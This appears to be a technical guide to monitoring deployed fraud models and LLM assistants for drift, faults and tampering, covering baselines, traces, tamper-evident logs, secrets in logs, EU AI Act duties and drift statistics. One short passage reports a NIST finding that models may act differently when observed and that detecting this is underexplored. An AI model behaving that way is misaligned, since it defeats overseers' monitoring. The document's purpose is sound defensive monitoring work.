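# Monitoring deployed machine learning and LLM pipelines for drift and tampering

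## What runs after deployment, and what can change

Monitoring a deployed machine learning system means collecting data from it while it runs and using that data to judge whether it still behaves as expected. A machine learning model is a function with parameters fitted to past data. Once deployed, it is part of a larger system of data feeds, servers, applications and people, any of which can change while the model file stays the same. The resulting failures are often silent. A system can stay available and answer every request in a valid format while its predictions get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026).

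*MLHOps* (2023) defines MLOps, short for machine learning operations, as the tools and engineering practices that teams use to standardize and automate the deployment, monitoring and maintenance of models. LLMOps extends MLOps to systems built on large language models (LLMs), where operators also have to manage prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the cost of each call, according to *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026).

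### One request through a fraud model

A card company, for example, might score every payment for fraud. When a customer pays in a shop, a message about the payment enters the company's data feed. A feature pipeline turns the message into features, the values the model expects, such as the amount, the type of merchant and the number of payments on the card in the past hour. The artifacts at this step, or stored items the company has deployed, are the pipeline's code, its software packages and the schema that fixes the name, type and unit of each field.

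The features go to a model server. At startup, the server fetched the model's weights from a model registry, which stores model versions and records which one the company has approved. The server runs from a container image, a file that bundles the code with the libraries it needs. If the model returns a score of 0.93 and a configuration file sets the threshold at 0.90, the system flags the payment and either blocks it or sends it to a reviewer.

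The correct answer, or label, comes last. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a card company learns whether a payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when customers report charges they did not make. The paper calls this interval the blind period. Some labels never come. For example, if the company blocked the payment, the cardholder has no charge to report.

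### One request through an LLM application

The same company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, and a customer asks it why a payment failed. The application searches a retrieval index, which stores the company's help pages and policies, and takes the passages closest to the question. It inserts the question and the passages into a prompt template, the fixed text that sets out the assistant's role and rules. It then sends the finished prompt to an LLM gateway, a proxy that holds the company's keys for model providers and routes requests to them. The gateway's configuration determines which model receives the prompt.

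When the text reaches the model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units the model processes. The model may first output a tool call, in this example to look up the payment in a database. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt through the gateway again. This can happen several times before the customer sees an answer.

The artifacts along this route are the retrieval index, the template, the gateway configuration, the tool definitions, the tokenizer and the weights. When an outside provider hosts the model, the company has no access to the tokenizer or the weights and sees only the model's name and its answers.

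An LLM pipeline gets no later signal, like the chargeback that follows a fraudulent payment, to show whether its answer was right. The final text can also hide how the pipeline produced it. Naveed and colleagues mention loops, invalid tool arguments and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. An operator therefore needs a trace, the linked record of every prompt, retrieval, tool call and output behind one answer. The trace has to record retrieval separately from generation, because a poor answer may come from a missing passage or from a model that misused a good one. *RAGOps* (2025) still found only limited support for observing the retrieval step.

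### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the features of a payment and Y for its label, fraudulent or genuine. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, sets out:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In December customers make more large online purchases. A large online purchase is exactly as likely to be fraudulent as it was in October, but the model meets more of them.
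- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. A criminal group buys a batch of stolen card numbers and uses them in the usual way. Fraud becomes more common, and each fraudulent payment looks like the earlier ones.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. Criminals start making small supermarket purchases of a sort that used to be almost always genuine. The same features now carry different odds of fraud.

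The strict form of concept drift in that paper also holds P(X) fixed. Names vary elsewhere, which matters when reading a tool's documentation. Solozobov calls label shift "prior probability shift". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions rather than in the true outcomes.

The categories overlap more than the definitions suggest. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the genuine ones, it flags 2.8% of all payments, and 29% of those are fraud. If the fraud rate doubles and nothing else changes, the model flags 3.6% of payments, and 45% of those are fraud. This is pure label shift, since P(X|Y) has not changed, but P(Y|X) has changed too because a flagged payment is now more likely to be fraudulent. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), label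 shift normally changes P(Y|X).

A changed fraud rate alone therefore does not identify the kind of shift. In the data that *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined, the fraud rate fell from 4.32% in the first time window to 3.13% in the third, then rose to 3.75% in the fourth. The paper describes this as a moderate label shift and reports two checks for concept drift. The first found no significant drop in the model's performance, which the paper rightly treats as insufficient alone. The second used a classifier to distinguish payments in the training period from later ones. Adding the fraud labels to its inputs did not help, as it should have if P(Y|X) had changed noticeably. The mix of payments probably changed, and this changed the fraud rate. The paper interprets its later results as occurring under covariate shift.

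Both of those checks needed labels. Without labels, an operator can watch only the inputs and the model's outputs, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calls a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged "invisible in principle" under those conditions. The paper injected shifts into several datasets and tested a detector for a pretrained model of tabular data. The concept shifts destroyed the model's accuracy, but the detector's scores stayed at their no-shift levels. Shifts in label frequencies barely affected accuracy, and the detector caught them wherever they changed P(X) substantially. The result on one heart-disease dataset was unclear because the detector's score was already high before any shift was injected.

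Solozobov found the same pattern in about 590,000 card transactions, using artificial drift and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected covariate drift and mixed drift in every window but missed concept drift that left P(X) unchanged. Milder, natural shifts may well be harder to detect than the injected ones. The miss is a more reliable result than the perfect detection rate because it follows from the mathematics. Concept drift of this kind also matters most for fraud, because criminals have every reason to make their payments resemble legitimate ones.

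### Drift, fault and tampering

All three kinds of shift are drift, meaning that the world changed and no one altered the system. A monitor's reading can also change because of a fault or tampering. A fault is an unintended change in the system itself, such as a serving bug or a broken data feed. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorized change to an artifact, its data or its environment.

Suppose the fraud team's dashboard shows that the share of flagged payments has risen from 2.8% to 3.6%. The doubled fraud rate described above would produce this rise. So would a fault in which one group of merchants starts sending amounts in cents when the pipeline expects whole units, which makes ordinary purchases look a hundred times larger and leads the model to flag 2.8% of genuine payments. An insider would also produce it by lowering the threshold without approval, perhaps to hide one payment in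 a longer review queue. The comparison below uses invented but consistent numbers.

| Situation | Fraud rate | Fraudulent payments flagged | Genuine payments flagged | All payments flagged | Fraud among flagged payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1% | 80% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 29% |
| Drift: fraud doubles | 2% | 80% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 45% |
| Fault: wrong unit in the feed | 1% | 80% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 22% |
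| Tampering: lowered threshold | 1% | 88% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 25% |

The alert is the same in all three cases. Once labels arrive, the last column separates the drift from the other two, but 22% and 25% are too close to tell the fault from the tampering. To tell those apart, the team needs evidence of whether the files in service match the approved ones, which signatures and provenance records can establish, and of who changed them. A careless edit of the threshold and a malicious one can still produce identical files, and only authorization and intent distinguish them. Approved releases also change the readings, so the team has to know what it shipped and when.

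In a statistical test, the fault in the example would look like covariate shift, because the test compares recorded values and the recorded amounts did change. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues lists wrong formats, missing values, corrupted data and pipeline bugs alongside drift as sources of trouble in production. It also groups malicious inputs with novel inputs, noise and drifted data as data unlike the training set. That grouping works for detection, but an investigator has to separate the inputs by cause.

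A hostile act is tampering only if it alters something in the system, including its data. A criminal who plants false fraud reports so that the next training run learns from them is tampering with the company's data. If he instead adapts his purchases to get past the model, the result is drift, because he has altered nothing in the system.

### What practitioners find difficult

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected practitioners' difficulties with monitoring. It held three workshops in April and May with about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies, and it reviewed 87 papers. An appendix gives the attendance as over 250, but its counts for the three workshops add up to 216. Rao, Keller and colleagues published the findings as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI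 Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, 2026). Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts by theme. The report records the difficulties people reported and does not test any monitoring method. It concentrates on generative AI, though Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

The themes gave six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

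- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

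Noticing drift, faults and tampering is a matter of functionality, operational and security monitoring.

The functionality barriers that Rao and colleagues list include detecting drift and degraded performance, and missing ground truth, since labels after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable. Participants also wanted baselines, meaning a recorded state and behaviour to compare later observations against, and thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale.

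The operational barrier is that the parts of a distributed system run separately and write separate logs, which operators find hard to capture and combine. When agents interact, communication delays also make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. For the assistant above, the records needed to explain a single wrong answer may be split across the gateway, the retrieval service and the payments database.

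The publication's security section does not discuss changed weights, templates or configurations, so it is less useful to an operator worried about altered files. The only barrier it treats as specific to security is deceptive behaviour, in which a model acts differently when it is being observed. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the publication, lists methods for detecting such behaviour as underexplored.

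Trusted methods are lacking in all six categories. Participants knew of no standard for judging their monitoring and no vetted list of third-party tools. They were often unsure what to measure, and one said it was unclear what the plan was after an anomaly appeared. Rao and colleagues add that useful methods may already exist in research that uses other terms.

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers monitoring methods described in 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are from outside academic publishing, including 39 websites of monitoring tools. The most common techniques are thresholds, instrumentation, automatic alerts and dashboards. For detection, sources on conventional models mainly describe distance measures between distributions, statistical tests and fixed rules. Sources on generative AI more often describe using a second language model to grade the outputs, with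 ordinary thresholds for latency, errors and cost. Because so many of the sources are vendor pages, these counts are better evidence of which methods are available than of which ones operators use.

There is little evidence that the techniques work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report one in live production. Coverage is also uneven. The review divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, model inference, agent steps, serving infrastructure and the business application. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. Feature drift and prediction drift are among the most commonly monitored properties, but only two sources cover concept drift, the kind most directly tied to wrong answers.

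Naveed and colleagues write that detecting drift "does not establish its cause or downstream consequence". Predictions can remain accurate after the input distribution shifts, and they can be wrong even when it is stable. The most commonly reported difficulty in their 94 sources is locating a cause among interacting components, which 31 of them mention. People still do most of this work by reading logs and traces manually.

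## Recording a baseline and keeping usable logs

The fraud team could tell a wrong unit in the data feed from a lowered threshold only by comparing the running system with the one it had approved. That comparison needs a baseline, which the team has to record before anything goes wrong. The baseline consists of an inventory of every artifact at release and a sample of the data and behaviour that the team accepted as normal. Logs provide the later observations to compare with both.

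### What to record at release

The inventory should record a digest for each file, a short value computed from the file's exact bytes, because someone can upload new content under an old file name or version tag. A customer cannot compute a digest for a model that an outside provider hosts, so for these models the inventory should record the most specific version name the provider offers.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
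|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Digest of every weight file and adapter | A replaced or corrupted file can keep its old name |
| Tokenizer | Digests of the vocabulary and its settings | The same weights behave differently if the text reaches them in different pieces |
| Container image and packages | Image digest, exact package versions and their digests | A library update can change calculations, and a malicious package runs with the service's permissions |
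| Feature pipeline and thresholds | Code version, schema, units, decision thresholds | Wrong units and edited thresholds change predictions while the weights stay the same |
| Prompt templates | Full text and digest | One edited sentence can affect every answer |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, token limit, stop sequences, seed | Answers can become longer, shorter or more erratic with no change of model |
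| Embedding model and index | Model version, and a dated snapshot of the index with its list of documents | Vectors from two embedding models are not comparable, and one new document can change an answer |
| Tool descriptions | Names, descriptions, parameters, server addresses | The model chooses its tools by reading these texts |
| Provider's model | Name requested, version returned, endpoint | A general model name can start to refer to a newer model |
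| Permissions | Who can change each artifact, and what data and tools the application can reach | The list narrows down who could have made a change |

Sampling settings control how a model picks each token from the candidates it has scored. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while top-k and top-p limit the number of candidates. The embedding model turns text into the vectors that a retrieval index searches.

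Gateway software belongs in the inventory too. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source LLM gateway, began moving system messages to a different part of the request for some traffic to Amazon's Bedrock service. This broke prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed. LiteLLM reported that, among customers who raised the problem, cache hit rates fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still succeeded and the answers were correct. An operator who had recorded the gateway's version and its usual cache hit rate could have linked the drop to the upgrade.

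Services also load files while they run. In January 2026, a malformed entry in LiteLLM's online price list made the gateway fall back silently to an old local copy. An inventory made only at release would not record this change, so the service should log a file's digest each time it loads the file.

Training and reference datasets also need identifiers. In guidance on record-keeping under the EU's AI Act, the aai-institute recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and a run identifier that lets a team reconstruct how it produced a model.

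To record a language model's baseline behaviour, the team should run each test question several times and keep all the answers, along with typical answer lengths, response times and tool calls. Rao and colleagues point out that a model can behave very differently under the same input conditions, so if the team stores only one answer per question, ordinary variation will later look like a change.

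### Choosing the reference data

To detect drift, a team compares current data with reference data, such as the training set. The training set is a better reference for inputs than for scores, because the model has fitted the training labels and its scores there are usually more confident than on new data. The team also has to undo any rebalancing before making the comparison. For example, teams often add extra fraud cases to a training set so that the model has enough to learn from. If fraud makes up 20% of the training set and 1% of real payments, the comparison will show a large shift on the first day.

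A validation set held back from training gives a fairer picture of scores and error rates. But if the team computed the validation features in a nightly batch job and the live service computes them with separate code, differences between the two programs will look like drift. A large gap on launch day is more likely to come from this kind of mismatch than from a sudden change in customers.

A recent window of live data avoids that mismatch because it comes from the service itself. But it has no labels at first, and it may cover an unusual season. It may also contain a fault or tampering that began before the window, which would then count as normal. It is sensible to keep the validation set as the reference for scores and errors, and to add a window of live data once the team has compared it with the validation set and checked the first labels.

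Some monitors use a rolling window, which moves forward each day and drops the oldest data. This suits seasonal data and shows sudden breaks clearly, but it can hide slow drift. Suppose the average payment grows by a fraction $g$ each week. Compared with the average from $k$ weeks earlier, the change is always

$$(1+g)^k - 1$$

The result does not depend on how long the drift has lasted, whereas the change from a fixed baseline after $t$ weeks is $(1+g)^t - 1$, which keeps growing.

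If the average payment grows by 1% a week and the alert threshold is 5%, a comparison with the previous week shows a 1% increase and a comparison with the average of the previous four weeks shows about 2.5%, so neither triggers an alert. The increase over a fixed baseline passes 5% in the fifth week and reaches 68% after a year. Moving baselines also help someone who tampers gradually, for example by planting a few more false fraud reports each week.

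A monitor can compare current data with both a fixed baseline and a rolling window. The team should replace the fixed baseline only after a review, normally at a new release, and keep the old one. If staff reset the baseline whenever an alert is inconvenient, it becomes a rolling window that moves at irregular intervals.

### Traces, metrics and audit logs

A metric is a number aggregated over many requests, such as the median response time or the tokens used per hour. Metrics take little space, so a company can keep them for years. A trace records the steps behind one request, so it can explain a single answer, which metrics cannot. An audit log records who did what to the system.

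Suppose the assistant starts advising customers to order a new card after any failed payment. A metric shows that its answers became shorter on Tuesday. Traces from Tuesday onwards contain an instruction that was absent on Monday. The audit log records which account edited the template and when.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for this kind of data, including naming conventions for generative AI. Each trace consists of spans, which are timed steps with named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates a trace in which one span covers a coding assistant's whole run and contains smaller spans for each model call and tool call. The same tools collect metrics for call duration and token use.

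The most useful fields for noticing a changed model in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* are the model requested and the model that responded. In the document's example values, these are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". If the second value changes while the first stays the same, the provider has probably switched versions. However, the response field is recommended rather than required, and it contains only the name that the provider's system returned. The provider field is weaker evidence because many services imitate OpenAI's interface, so the software may record "openai" when another company runs the model. The server address can help identify which system answered.

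Other fields hold the sampling settings, token counts, reasons for stopping, and the names and identifiers of tool calls. Retrieval has its own span, which can list each document's identifier and relevance score.

The pre-June 2026 edition of these conventions has no field for a template's version on model calls or for an index snapshot on retrievals. It also advises against recording full tool definitions by default because they can be large. An operator can fill these gaps by adding custom fields to each trace for a release identifier from the inventory and digests of any artifacts that change between releases.

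A gateway is a convenient place to collect traces because it can record every model call that passes through it. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway does not capture retrieval or tool calls inside the application, so the application needs its own instrumentation.

The conventions were still unfinished in late summer 2026. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June, and its notice on the old page, *Moved*, links readers to it. According to Wang, the new repository still labelled them "Development" on 21 August and had no official release.

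Field names have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a renamed provider field in 1.37 and a new retrieval span in 1.40. OpenTelemetry asks older software to keep producing the earlier names unless an operator opts in to the new ones. Two applications in the same company can therefore use different names for the same field, and a dashboard that searches for the old name may show a drop to zero after an upgrade. The inventory should record which version each application uses.

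### Making logs hard to alter

An insider who lowered the fraud threshold would have a reason to delete the record of the change. Append-only storage prevents this by blocking overwrites and deletions until a record's retention period ends. The log store should also be in a separate account with its own administrators. The production service can then add records but not change or remove them, and an attacker who takes over the production account does not gain control of the logs.

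Chained hashes make alterations visible. Each record $r_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\|$ joins the two values. If someone edits record 500 in a log of 10,000, the stored hash for record 500 no longer matches. They can hide the edit only by recalculating that hash and every later one.

Someone who can write to the whole log can change a record and recompute the hashes that follow in well under a second, so the chain offers little protection against him. The company has to copy the latest hash and record count regularly, for example every five minutes, to a place he cannot change. The copies also reveal when someone deletes the newest records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Changes made since the last copy can still go unnoticed.

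The log store should send an alert when anyone tries to delete records, shorten the retention period or switch logging off. It should also send one when records stop arriving, because an attacker may have blocked them. A service can write a short test record every minute so that a missing one is noticeable. These alerts should go to people who do not administer the production system.

None of these measures ensures that a record is accurate. An attacker who controls the application before it writes a record can make it write a false one, which the store will then preserve. As a partial check, the company can compare the number of requests in the application's traces with independent counts from the gateway and the provider's bill.

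### Personal data and secrets in logs

The assistant's prompts may contain a customer's name, payments and complaints, and the database lookups add more. Detailed traces copy this information into a second system, often one that more staff can open. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions, messages and outputs by default. Operators can choose to record them on the spans, but the conventions recommend this mainly for test environments. For production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and keeping only a reference in the trace.

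Separate storage also eases a conflict between privacy and log integrity. A company may have to erase a customer's messages even though its audit log cannot be edited. If the log holds only a reference and a keyed hash of the message, the company can delete the message and leave the chain intact. The hash needs a secret key because anyone could guess a short message, such as a card number, and check the guess against an ordinary hash.

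Logs can also capture passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, describes how this happened with guardrails, the checks that a gateway runs on prompts or answers. Some customers had written guardrails that returned the entire request instead of a short result. LiteLLM logged these requests with their original headers, including authorization headers with API keys in plain text.

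Administrators with access to spend logs could then see the keys in LiteLLM's interface, and anyone with access to the company's OpenTelemetry system could see them in traces. The flaw did not let callers bypass authentication or change what the model did. It affected only operators with such a guardrail, and exposed keys only to people with access to the resulting logs. The report lists the duration as unknown and gives no number of affected customers. LiteLLM told users to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later, check which logs they had kept, restrict access to them and replace any key that might have appeared there.

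Similar leaks have occurred elsewhere in the same software and in tools that connect to it. Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.11)* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which failures on a health-check page exposed unmasked authorization headers. Braintrust, which sells monitoring tools for LLM applications, found that its LiteLLM integration could record provider credentials in trace metadata. It fixed this by recording only parameters from a list of those known to be safe. This is safer than searching for fields with names like "password", because LiteLLM accepts provider-specific arguments under any name. Braintrust warned that its search for affected traces could miss credentials for the same reason.

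Redaction can also cause failures. In August 2026, a LiteLLM developer passed the gateway's record of failed attempts through an existing function that masked credentials. The record contained a reference to itself, and each copy roughly doubled its size. In early September, one customer's provider kept failing while a separate database was unreachable, and the gateway logged the growing record on every request. One process reached 61 GB of memory and the customer's service went down. Redaction code runs on live requests, so it needs tests with failed and repeated requests as well as normal ones.

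| Approach | What an investigator keeps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | The exact text and steps behind every answer | Highest storage cost and the most personal data and secrets at risk |
| Redaction | The structure of every request, with sensitive parts removed | Can remove the evidence, and can miss secrets in unexpected fields |
| Sampling | Complete traces for a fraction of requests | Rare events may leave no trace |

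Sampling works better for drift than for tampering. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 requests a day, and 2.8% of them normally involve a failed tool call. A 1% sample holds 1,000 traces, so the standard error on that share is about half a percentage point. A rise to 3.6% would be hard to confirm in one day but clear after a week. If a tampered document affects only 20 requests, the sample has an 82% chance of missing all of them ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$).

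A company can combine the approaches by computing metrics from all requests before sampling, so the counts remain exact, and keeping every trace with an error or an unusual tool call. It has to choose which traces to keep after the requests finish, because it can't tell at the start whether a call will fail. It can keep full content in a restricted store for a shorter period. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software with a content-upload function should call it whether or not sampling keeps the span, which allows for this separate storage.

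### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, and certain safety components of products such as medical devices. Annex III's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would cover a model that scores loan applicants but not the card company's fraud model.

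Under the Act, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it. One company can be both.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by providers and deployers.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial-services law already requires, as the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out.
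- Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and to keep logs for at least six months, a period that BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, also gives.
- Article 72 requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on performance after release.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

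The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of these duties. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products under Annex I. The same dates apply to most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, which also contains Articles 19 and 26.

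The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so providers may not have until 2027 or 2028 to prepare for incident reporting. The articles' practical effect before then is less clear, because both concern high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III.

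Article 12 leaves most of the content of a log to the provider. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not require hash chains or append-only storage. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is a proposed reading of the Act, but it points to a practical problem. A log may show that a reviewer approved a blocked payment but not what information the reviewer saw.

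The six-month minimum can also be too short for an investigation. In Solozobov's simulations, labels arrive up to 180 days after a prediction. At that delay, a company that deletes its logs at six months has only a few days to compare the label with the prediction.

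## Detecting drift in predictive models

Once it has a baseline and logs, the fraud team can automatically compare live payments with the reference data. The team should first run the checks that need the least compute, because a broken data feed can trigger every statistical test at once.

### Schema and missing-value checks

A schema check uses fixed rules to test whether each record has the expected fields, the right types, and values within an allowed range or list. Batch checks cover the number of rows, the age of the newest record, duplicates, and the share of missing values in each field. Together, these checks take one pass over the data, so the company can check every payment.

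*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organizations, mostly in banking, finance and e-commerce. In five sessions, participants described tracking summaries of the model's input features, such as the share of missing values. In six, they described tracking summaries of its predictions. Participants in only two sessions mentioned explicit rules for feature values, such as requiring a user's age to be between 18 and 100.

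These checks miss values that are valid but have the wrong meaning. Under the wrong-unit fault described earlier, a purchase of 30 arrives as 3,000 and passes a rule that allows anything up to 10,000. The median amount for each merchant group would reveal the fault, because it would jump a hundredfold.

Default values can also hide missing data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service whose pipeline counts each user's recent activity. When an identifier mismatch breaks the link between users and their events, the pipeline fills the counts with zeros. The missing-value rate stays at zero, and active customers look inactive. The team should count missing values before the pipeline fills them in, and track the share of zeros afterwards.

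Slow changes in valid data pass all of these checks, as *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) notes. To find them, the team has to compare distributions.

### Measures for single features

The fraud team divides payment amounts into four bins, with boundaries that put 25% of the reference payments in each. In the current data, the bins hold 20%, 22%, 26% and 32%. The table shows how each bin contributes to three common measures.

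| Bin | Reference | Current | Stability index | Chi-square, 1,000 payments | Gap in cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest amounts | 25% | 20% | 0.0112 | 10.0 | 5 points |
| Second | 25% | 22% | 0.0038 | 3.6 | 8 points |
| Third | 25% | 26% | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 7 points |
| Largest amounts | 25% | 32% | 0.0173 | 19.6 | 0 points |
| Result | | | 0.033 (sum) | 33.6 (sum) | 8 points (largest) |

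The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. If $p_i$ is the reference share of bin $i$ and $q_i$ its current share, then

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

By convention, many teams treat a population stability index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.2 as an alarm. The index needs only a count for each bin, so it takes very little computation. It misses any movement within a bin, and its value depends on where the team draws the boundaries. An empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so software usually adds a small constant, which can then determine much of the result.

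Pearson's chi-square test works on the same counts and suits categories such as merchant type. With $n$ current payments and a fixed reference, the statistic is

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = n\sum_i \frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

where $O_i$ is the observed count and $E_i = np_i$ the expected one. The test ignores the order of the bins, so a move to the neighbouring bin counts as much as a move to the far end. It also becomes unreliable when the expected counts are very small, and a common rule asks for at least five per bin.

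The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{cur}}(x)|$$

With $m$ reference and $n$ current values, the 5% threshold is roughly $1.36\sqrt{1/m + 1/n}$. In the example, $D$ is at least 0.08. Sorting the values takes most of the computing time. The test is poor at detecting changes in the tails, which matters for fraud. If only the largest 0.5% of payments change, $D$ can't exceed 0.005, and the team would need about 74,000 current payments to distinguish that gap from chance, even with a very large reference sample.

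The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest:

$$W_1 = \int |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{cur}}(x)|\,dx$$

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the four bins were risk grades from 1 to 4, the result would be 0.20 grades. The distance is in the feature's own units, so it is easy to interpret, but no single threshold works for every feature. It is also very sensitive to outliers. One mistaken payment of 1,000,000 among 10,000 ordinary ones adds about 100 to the distance but at most 0.0001 to $D$.

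### Effect size and sample size

If the current sample contains 100 payments, the chi-square statistic is 3.4, below the 5% threshold of 7.8 for four bins. Chance alone would produce a value of 3.4 or more about a third of the time. With 1,000 payments and the same shares, the statistic is 33.6, and the probability falls to about two in ten million. The stability index is 0.033 in both cases.

Chi-square grows in proportion to the sample size, so this shift becomes significant at 233 payments. A company that tests a million payments a day would find even a shift with an index of 0.00001 significant. At that volume almost every feature changes "significantly" every day, and the p-value doesn't show which changes matter. In practice, the reference is also a sample. If it too held 1,000 payments, the two-sample test would give 16.3, which is smaller but still highly significant.

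The stability index has the opposite weakness, because it takes no account of chance. With $B$ bins and no drift at all, its expected value is approximately

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With four bins, 100 current payments and a large reference, random variation alone would produce a value of about 0.03, close to the observed 0.033. With 1,000 payments, it would produce only about 0.003.

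Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using random batches from a census dataset with 14 features. The simulation used the population stability index with ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day and on 29 days at 100 records. The average fell to 12 days at 150 records and fewer than two at 200, with almost no alarms at 300. Sampling noise alone would give an average index of only 0.09 at 100 records, so rare values and nearly empty bins probably caused many of the alarms.

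The team therefore needs evidence that a change is larger than chance would produce, and a separate threshold for how large a change deserves attention. To set that threshold, the team can fix the batch size, calculate the index between pairs of ordinary past weeks, and place the alarm above nearly all of those values. A threshold set this way accounts for normal variation between weeks, which a textbook threshold ignores.

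*Augur* (2022) proposes choosing drift measures and thresholds while the model is still in development. Its tools analyse how the model responds to drift, and developers use the results to decide what to monitor after release. The advantage is that the alarm level depends on the drift's effect on the model, whereas a fixed threshold such as 0.1 is the same for a feature the model barely uses and for one that decides most predictions. The paper calls its experiments an initial demonstration, so they support the procedure more than any particular threshold.

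### Tests on all features together

Single-feature tests can't detect a change in how features combine. Suppose 10% of payments are large, 10% happen at night, and 1% are both. If the share that are both later rises to 5% while the other two shares stay at 10%, each feature's distribution is unchanged, so every test in the previous sections returns zero.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar records and a low one to dissimilar records. A common choice is $k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma}$. For reference records $x, x'$ and current records $z, z'$:

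$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

If the two sets come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To obtain a p-value, software pools the records, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the original split did. The number of kernel values to compute grows with the square of the sample size, so two sets of 10,000 records need 400 million.

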